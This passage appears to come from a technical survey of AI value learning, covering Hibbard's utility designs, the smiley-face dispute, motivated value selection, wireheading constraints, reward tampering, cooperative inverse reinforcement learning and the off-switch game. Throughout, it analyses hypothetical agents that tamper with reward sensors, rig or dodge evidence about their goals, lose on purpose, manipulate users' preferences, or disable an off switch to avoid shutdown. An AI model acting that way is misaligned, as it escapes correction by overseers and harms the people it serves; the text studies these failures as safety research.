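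Hibbard proved that an agent that judges changes by its current utility function will not rewrite that function, whether or not the function is based on a model. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and that it discounts the future at a constant rate. The last assumption excludes the agent with a fixed ten-step horizon, which had a reason to modify itself.

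### Smiles and smiley faces

Hibbard had encountered the problem of matching descriptions a decade earlier. His magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their values. These machines would also learn to predict happiness, so that they could work toward people's future happiness. Hibbard warned against reducing this to average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

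Yudkowsky criticized the column in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a superintelligent machine with these values would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

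Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that the difficulty lies in how the machine generalizes from its training examples, not in whether it can tell molecular smileys from real smiles. Suppose the examples are photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, each labeled as a smile or not. A rule that counts a molecular smiley as a smile and a rule that doesn't can both fit every label. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort those images into smiles and everything else is 2 raised to that number. Any realistic set of examples leaves a vast number of these possibilities open. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It had learned to recognize clouds instead, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on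 cloudy days.

Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. Yudkowsky answered in a June 2006 e-mail that the problem affects supervised learning in general, and that a machine doesn't check its learned values for faults and submit them for correction, because it acts on those values. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile", and once it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

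Hibbard was right that a very intelligent machine would know the difference between a face and a drawing. Its model would represent them separately, so a designer's description could be matched to faces alone. But a better model of the world doesn't determine whether the description refers to faces or drawings, just as it doesn't determine whether a description refers to the soil or the sensor reading.

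Hibbard had already changed his proposal by 2006. In an e-mail that June, he explained that machines in a 2004 paper would continually relearn how to recognize people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people they currently recognized. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine could mass-produce things that it counted as people agreeing. He also argued that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would fix people's faces in permanent smiles. The dispute also reached AGI-11, where Yudkowsky (2011) cited both the column and Hibbard's reply in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

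Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different fault in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, writing that a machine built on his idea would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the true error and said it made the smiley-face argument moot. That error does defeat the original proposal, but any design that learns values from examples still faces the question of how a machine extends a concept beyond its examples. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) used the smiley faces again, this time against value-learning algorithms in general.

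### Asking simulated people

Hibbard's replacement was *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which he presented at AGI-12, the next conference in the series, where it won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper. Hibbard started from evidence that people can't accurately write down their own values. Translation software had faced a similar difficulty, and programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than those that followed rules written by linguists. He inferred that statistical learning might work for values too. But learning people's values requires a powerful AI system, which isn't safe until it has learned them.

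Hibbard therefore divided the work between two systems. The modeling system receives a record of people, their surroundings and their conversations, and computes the program that most probably produced it. The system outputs only this program, which includes a model of every person. An accurate model also requires a record of how the world responds to actions, so many separate AI agents of human-level ability act and talk with people in the modeling system's place.

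Hibbard proved that the modeling system will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The record is complete before the system starts computing, so its report cannot change the record, and the system makes no predictions about the report's effects. The proof is sound for the system he defined, but he assumed without proof that the human-level agents are safe, and building such agents is a good part of the problem.

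Hibbard also showed that the computation is finite. A program that simply lists a record's observations fits that record perfectly. If this program is *n* bits long, it scores 4⁻ⁿ, because his prior divides a program's weight by four for every bit. Any longer program scores less, so the search can stop at *n* bits. The search would still take impossibly long for any sizable record, and he listed practical methods as future work.

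The acting system then uses the model to judge possible futures. It has each modeled person rate a future from 0 to 1, so it relies on predicted human ratings, much as today's reward models do. A modeled person can give different ratings with different probabilities, and the system takes the average. A modeled person can also rate a huge number of detailed futures, including ones the real person would never have thought of when listing their values.

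In simplified notation, the utility of a future *z* combines the ratings of all *N* people:

$$u(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} f\big(R_d(\text{now},z)\big)$$

Here *R*(now, *z*) is the rating that person *d*, as they are now, would give to that future. The function *f* always rises, but less steeply at higher ratings, so the system gains more by helping the people who are worst off. Hibbard didn't choose a particular function, but *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2 would qualify. With this function, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.135 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 0.065.

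Averaging requires a common scale, as it did for Dewey's pool of utility functions. Hibbard assumed that limiting everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1 provides one. But someone whose ratings span that whole range will have more influence than someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6, whether or not the first person cares more. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called his use of *f* "a hack" and saw no good theoretical answer to how to combine people's values.

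Hibbard offered no proof that the acting system would avoid all unintended behavior. He acknowledged that the modeled people only visualize a future and don't live in it, and that human values don't satisfy the axioms behind utility functions. He was still confident that the system would never choose an action that caused human extinction, because every sane person would rate that outcome close to 0. That conclusion depends on the models of people being accurate and on the visualization showing them what matters. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which develops the design, Hibbard described it as "collectivist and intrusive" and at odds with his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He preferred it because he thought competition between many powerful AI systems could be dangerous.

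### Fixing people's values at the present

The word "now" in the formula corrects the 2001 error. Suppose a garden's owner would rate a thriving garden 0.9 and a neglected one 0.1, and that a drug would make the owner delighted with any garden. If the system went by the owner's future ratings, it would neglect the garden and supply the drug, because the drugged owner would rate the result 1. Today's owner, shown the same future, might rate it 0.1 or less. The system can't improve today's ratings by changing the owner tomorrow, so it has no such reason to supply the drug.

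Hibbard explained his own refusal to take methamphetamine in the same way. He cared about his health and his wife when he decided, and he could foresee that addiction would stop him from valuing them. Hutter had attributed people's avoidance of hard drugs to long-term survival, but Hibbard's explanation also covers a drug that would be perfectly safe for the user.

The design also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, which its makers compile when they switch on the acting system. Otherwise the system could raise its utility by creating new people who were easy to please. But people born later have no say, except to the extent that those on the list care about them. People's values also change as they learn and grow older, and the system would go on serving the old ones. The people on the list may approve of such changes in advance, though. Hibbard said in 2019 that how people would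 rate a future in which their values had changed was still "an interesting question".

Another drawback is that the acting system's estimate of what people value depends only on the record up to the moment it was switched on. It will still seek information about the world, so a courier built this way would phone to find out where its owner was, but not to ask whether the owner preferred a hot sandwich or a fast delivery, because the answer couldn't change the ratings it was working for. Dewey's value learner would ask about the preference if the answer might affect its choice.

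In 2012 Hibbard wrote that the system should periodically redefine its utility function to keep up with people's changing values, but he saw risks in this. His proof that agents keep their utility functions wouldn't apply, because the update would be part of the system's definition and not an action it chose. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes the resulting dilemma. If the system plans around people's future values, it has an incentive to change those values. If it plans by their present values, it may try to remove the scheduled update, because the update would make it pursue what it currently considers the wrong thing.

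Hibbard's solution was to let the values evolve but to give a value of 0 to any action that raises people's ratings by changing the people. To detect this, the system compares two ratings of the same events, one by people as they were before the action and one by people as they are afterward. In the garden example, the owner's rating of the neglected garden rises from 0.1 to 1 after the drug. Because the events are the same, the whole increase comes from the change in the owner, so giving the drug gets a value of 0. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time, while looser versions use the average or the trend.

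The rule doesn't distinguish a drug from a good gardening course. If lessons taught the owner to enjoy wildflowers, the owner would rate the same overgrown garden more highly, and the strict rule would give the lessons no value. Because the rule scores past actions, its protection also depends on the system generalizing correctly to actions it hasn't tried. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the system would do this, and suggested that designers estimate the probability instead.

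## How a value learner can still manipulate the evidence about its goal

Bayes' rule explains Dewey's remark that a value learner with coherent probabilities cannot purposely shift its own beliefs about its goal. Before phoning its owner, the courier gives "home" a probability of 50%. The call will move this to 100% or 0%, which the courier considers equally likely, so its expected probability after the call is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before. The courier can therefore expect to learn something from the call without expecting a particular answer.

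In Dewey's notation, this means that for every utility function *U* and every action *a*:

$$\sum_{H}P_1(H\mid h,a)\,P_2(U\mid H)=P(U\mid h)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *a*. The equation holds if P₁ and P₂ come from a single probability distribution over histories and utility functions, and if the right utility function is a fact that the agent cannot change. But Dewey's formula allows designers to write P₁ and P₂ separately. Suppose they decide that any text message with an address in it settles where the sandwich should go. The courier can then text itself "home". P₁ predicts that the message will arrive, P₂ then gives *U*(home) a probability of 1, and the plan scores 1, which beats the 0.9 for phoning. A coherent agent would learn nothing from a message it had written itself, but this courier treats the message as proof because its designers didn't account for the sender in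 their rule for evidence.

### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this kind of behavior "motivated value selection". *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. It has already worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake".

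If the agent asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still be undecided, so it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask. It already knows what the answer will be, but its beliefs about its goal won't change until somebody tells it. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to hear an answer it already knew. Armstrong listed subtler ways for a capable agent to manipulate the answer, such as asking people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, and using leading questions.

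His remedy was to require what Bayes' rule gives a coherent agent automatically. He called it "conservation of expected ethics":

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid a)\big]=P(u)\quad\text{for every utility function } u \text{ and action } a$$

An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must then already value only cake, so it scores 1 whether or not it asks. An agent that doesn't know the answer can still learn by asking, because the condition applies only to the average over possible answers.

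Armstrong found that this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three units of cake or one of death, or the reverse, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without further information, it will make three of the easier one and score 1.5 on average. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the harder option is the right one. If it listened, it would make one of the harder option and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet cake and death each have a probability of 50% whether it listens or not, so the condition holds. To exclude such cases, Armstrong required the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is the easy one". He didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger version, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

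He therefore also described an agent that switches from one utility function to another when it receives a signal, and has its score adjusted to compensate. If it expects 10 from its old function and 4 from the new one, the switch adds 6 to its score, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the signal. The drawbacks are that the agent has no reason to seek the signal and would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present function.

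### Two sets of beliefs about reward

A designer needs a condition that an agent can check before it acts. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), presented at the AGI-16 conference, gave one for agents that learn their goal from rewards. In the paper's model, the agent acts once and receives one reward. A referee looks at the state of the world, which includes the state of the agent's sensor, and sends the agent that state's true utility as a reward. The sensor may alter this number before it reaches the agent.

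It has two probability distributions. The first, *B*, predicts what will happen. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of then observing reward *r*. If the sensor in state *s* always shows 1, *B*(1 | *s*) is 1. The second distribution, *C*, is about the utility function, and it takes every reward at face value. When reward *r* arrives in state *s*, the agent rules out each function that gives *s* a different number and rescales the rest:

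$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}\ \text{ if } u(s)=r,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*C*(*r* | *s*) is the total prior probability of the functions that give *s* the value *r*. Like Dewey's agent, this one judges an action by the utility functions it will believe in afterward:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

The innermost sum is the average value of *s* according to the functions that survive. But every surviving function gives *s* the value *r*, so the average is *r*, and the formula becomes

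$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,r$$

This is the expected reward. The agent keeps a distribution over utility functions and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it values every action exactly as a plain reward maximizer does, so it has the same incentive to wirehead.

Everitt and Hutter removed the incentive by restricting the agent's actions. It may take an action only if *B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward and every state that might result. In other words, the rewards it expects to see must be as likely as its beliefs about the goal imply. *B*(*r* | *s*) then cancels the denominator *C*(*r* | *s*), which gives

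$$\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

The first equation is Armstrong's original condition, applied to each state. The second no longer includes the reward, so the agent can no longer gain by changing what it will observe. It still learns from the reward once the reward arrives.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrated the difference with a chess program that considers two utility functions. The right one, *u*₁, penalizes losing, while *u*₂ rewards it:

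| Result | *u*₁ (probability 2/3) | *u*₂ (probability 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| The program loses | −1 | 1 |

The program can bring about either result and can also alter its sensor. Suppose it loses on purpose and makes the sensor show 1. Only *u*₂ gives a lost game the value 1, so the probability of *u*₂ rises from 1/3 to 1, and the program values the plan at 1. A neutral position is worth 0. The unconstrained program therefore loses and tampers with the sensor, making the less likely function look certain because that function is easier to satisfy.

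The constraint rules this plan out because *B* gives the reward of 1 a probability of 1, while *C* gives it only 1/3. The constrained program could still lose with an honest sensor, but losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

The constraint doesn't rule out every sensor that gives false readings. If the two functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would show each reading with probability 1/2 after a lost game, just as *C* implies. The swap would pass even though it would teach the program the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter wrote that the swap also passes with their own probabilities, but by their definition it fails in the lost position, where the swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3. They relied on the program having no incentive to make such a swap.

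They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each of which combined one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3. There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could move to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state whose sensor showed 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent chose from its permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with honest sensors. The simulation confirms the algebra, but an agent that can move to any state it chooses faces none of the difficulties of a real one.

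### What the result needs

The most demanding assumption is that *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is honest. Anything the agent can predict about honest rewards must already be part of its beliefs about the goal. Armstrong's agent violates this because it knows that the answer will be "cake" but still gives death a probability of 50%. Everitt and Hutter suggested finding a few states in which the sensor is certain to be honest and calculating *C* from the rewards *B* predicts there. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, but Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this for a large or infinite pool of utility functions.

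The pool might contain a function that values whatever the sensor shows. This function fits every possible reward, so no evidence can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hoped that its prior probability would be too small to matter. They also assumed that at least one action satisfies the constraint and that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it.

Finally, the proof covers only one action and one reward. If an agent maximized the last formula above at each step, using its current *C*, its goal would change with every reward. It would then have a reason to stop itself from learning, as Hibbard's system had when it planned by people's present values. The paper lists the extension to many steps as an open question.

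### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn and act over many steps, and distinguishes two properties of learning processes. Its "reward functions" score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's policy cannot change the average of the utility functions the agent expects to end up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if the right function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not determine it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

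In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent it asks. Success is worth 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function.

| What the child believes about its parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | None on average, but it decides the career if they disagree | Unriggable, but influenceable |
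| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case the child asks its mother, and would do so even if asking her lowered the reward by 1 under both functions, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking her would then be worse under both functions, giving 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and his coauthors proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. Any riggable process leads to such a loss under some reassignment of its utility functions.

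Unriggable processes can fail in a different way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white (heads) or black (tails), and the program's goal is to win with that color. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal, so that it becomes a win for the other side. Each goal has a probability of one-half whether or not the program does this, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the goal because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would forbid this, since the reversal changes the probability of "white should win" given heads from 1 to 0.

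The four authors compared an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one on the child's problem, using a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The father was closer than the mother, but the mother's answer counted as correct. The counterfactual learner pursues the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which in this case was to go straight to the mother.

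| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's behavior | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

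In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to its mother for an answer it can already predict, because only an answer it hears counts as evidence about its goal. The second row is Armstrong's cake problem again. The learner knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them to keep the banker function's probability at 50%.

The counterfactual learner works like an agent told to maximize whatever its owners would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what they would have written. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable if the agent can work out what would have happened. But Armstrong and his coauthors conceded that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to choose between settling the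 rules of learning in advance and being able to correct them later.

### Where the protection ends

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines what uninfluenceable learners still have reason to do. One kind treats the intended goal as a hidden fact and people's words and actions as evidence of it. Under some assumptions about what that evidence can affect, such an agent has reason to interfere with the evidence only to make it more informative. Its uncertainty about the goal can therefore keep it from avoiding a question because it dislikes the likely answer, or from forging a reply, which would give it no information about the goal.

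A desire for better evidence can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The protection also depends on the rule that connects evidence to goals, which the designers still have to supply. The common assumption that people act more or less rationally doesn't account for data the agent has tampered with. A wrong rule can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

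In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed scoring each action as if certain parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, developed the way they would after a default action. A system that recommends articles then gains nothing by changing those beliefs. It may still change them by accident, so the design is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues noted that several earlier methods, including work on reward tampering and online reward learning, had assumed this without acknowledging it.

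All of these designs also need a fixed answer to what the owner wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change that answer. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would rate the first at −100, but it would convert him, and he would rate each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third on. A system that always uses Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one.

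A more practical proposal is to have people rate each action separately instead of rating their overall satisfaction. According to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a later change in the user's preferences then can't raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favor such actions. But Carroll and colleagues showed that systems that look only one step ahead can still gain from influencing users when the influence raises reward immediately, as clickbait does.

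Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies. They assumed that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how these would change. A value learner's uncertainty can't help with this problem, because more evidence about Bob wouldn't determine which of his preferences should count.

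## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the case for deference

Dewey left designers to decide what counts as evidence about the right utility function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that the evidence should come from a person who knows the goal and benefits if the machine learns it. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, included Stuart Russell, who had posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998.

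*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes a naive plan researchers had at the time: take a large record of human behavior, such as the internet, infer a reward function from it, and train a machine to maximize that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in copying a reward function from behavior. First, a machine that watched people in the morning might learn to get coffee for itself rather than for them. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because a learner also needs to see where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

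### The rules of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, has two players, a human and a machine, who share one reward function. Chance first picks a starting state of the world and a value of θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the machine doesn't, though both know how probable each value was. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Together they try to maximize

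$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^{H}_t,a^{R}_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state at step *t*, the two *a*'s are the human's and the machine's actions, and γ discounts later rewards. The machine never observes the reward, so it has no reward signal to tamper with.

The possible values of θ correspond to Dewey's pool of utility functions, and the machine's probabilities for them correspond to his P₂. In a CIRL game, the machine updates these probabilities from the human's actions using Bayes' rule. θ is drawn at random before anyone acts, so the machine can't change the goal, and the learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. The model therefore leaves out people whose preferences change during the game.

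CIRL's main addition to Dewey's model is the human's incentives. Dewey's courier could phone its owner, but the model gave the owner no reason to answer helpfully. In a CIRL game, the human gets more reward when the machine understands the goal. This gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, even though the reward function has no separate term for teaching or learning.

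### Why the machine's belief is enough

Problems with two players who know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In a CIRL game, θ is the only thing the players don't both know, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for a single agent. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the human a table that lists an action for every possible θ. The human looks up the true θ and takes the action listed for it. The coordinator then updates the probability of each θ based on which rows of the table contain that action.

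The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, regardless of how long the history is. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the machine's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ.

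The reduced problem is still large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tables to choose from at each step. Real people also haven't agreed on a table with their machine in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied players who meet repeatedly and gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that case. They measured performance by how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

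### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each if it is in between. If the machine observes two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The machine gets no more information before it acts, so it can plan with the mean. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75.

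| What the machine has seen | Mean of θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The machine's inference depends on the human's whole policy as well as the action, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of such games. A human who ignored the machine and made the more valuable items would make two staples for any θ below 1/2. The same two staples would then imply a mean θ of 1/4, and 90 more would be worth 67.5.

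Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an expert ignores the machine in this way, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this isn't always the human's best policy. For a human with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, and a machine that assumes expert behavior responds by making 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the machine infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.1. Making one of each is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. That range is narrow, so averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

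Teaching made a larger difference in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of the task the human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting point. The reward at each location was a weighted sum of three or ten known features, and θ gave the weights. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best location and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator chose a path τ by the rule

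$$\arg\max_{\tau}\ \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with goal θ. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to make the two totals match.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random values of θ. With either number of features, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations and inferred a reward function closer to the true one. In one example, the expert's path taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was, while the instructive path visited both good areas. The robot learned best when it expected a somewhat imperfect human. It learned nothing if it expected random behavior, and if it expected perfection, it could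 not distinguish between the many goals that predicted the same path. However, both players were programs, and the teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which few owners of a real machine would know.

### The off-switch game

A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason. In their game, a robot is considering an action. The human knows the action's value to them, *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

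Suppose the greenhouse robot is considering cutting back a vine. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants this, in which case *U* = 10, and a 40% chance that the owner doesn't, in which case *U* = −10.

| Robot's choice | Owner wants the vine cut (60%) | Owner doesn't (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0, because the owner switches it off | 6 |

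Waiting beats the next best choice by 4. This is the value of information again, with the owner's veto in the place of the courier's phone call. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain from waiting as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead. They proved that Δ is never negative if the human decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either above or below zero. The veto has to carry information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever the owner wanted, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the robot would do better to cut at once.

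People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting only if ε is below 40%. A robot that was already 95% sure the owner wanted the vine cut would wait only if the owner erred less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A larger possible loss makes it defer to less reliable owners. If cutting an unwanted vine had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, the same 95% confident robot would wait for an owner with an error rate of up to about 34%. From the robot's point of view, an owner can also err by not knowing something the robot has seen.

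For a machine whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and the human more discerning. The second is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool, because the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief the machine holds and any kind of human irrationality, and found that the machine's choice depends on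 only five statistics.

Making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants can make it safer, but also makes it less useful. In a version where the machine also got a noisy reading of what the human wanted, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer to the human but worse at picking a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

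### When the machine has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named an important limitation of the off-switch game, which is that the machine can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. Suppose the greenhouse robot could disable its switch, read its owner's gardening diary and then decide. If the diary settles the question, this plan is worth 6, the same as waiting for an owner who never errs. If the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

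Yudkowsky called the general difficulty the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine that defers because it has something to learn will stop once it has learned it. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even while uncertain, so that it can finish learning and then act. Making some of the uncertainty permanent doesn't help, because the machine would then act on the average of the remaining goals.

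*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's center at Berkeley, illustrates this with a machine that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about which color that is. The machine would have good reason to ask people about colors, but their answers would not change its plan to make paperclips.

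The usual reply is that resistance does no harm if the machine has learned the right goal. A contributor to *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* argued that if the other difficulties disappeared, such a system would be "aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. This holds if the right goal was among the possibilities the machine considered and its rule for learning from evidence was sound. But people want an off switch mainly in case those conditions fail, and then the machine's uncertainty doesn't protect them.

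### When the machine's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such failures would look in a machine that takes orders. At each step, a human orders an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate. If its model is correct, the optimal robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the human sometimes gives bad orders.

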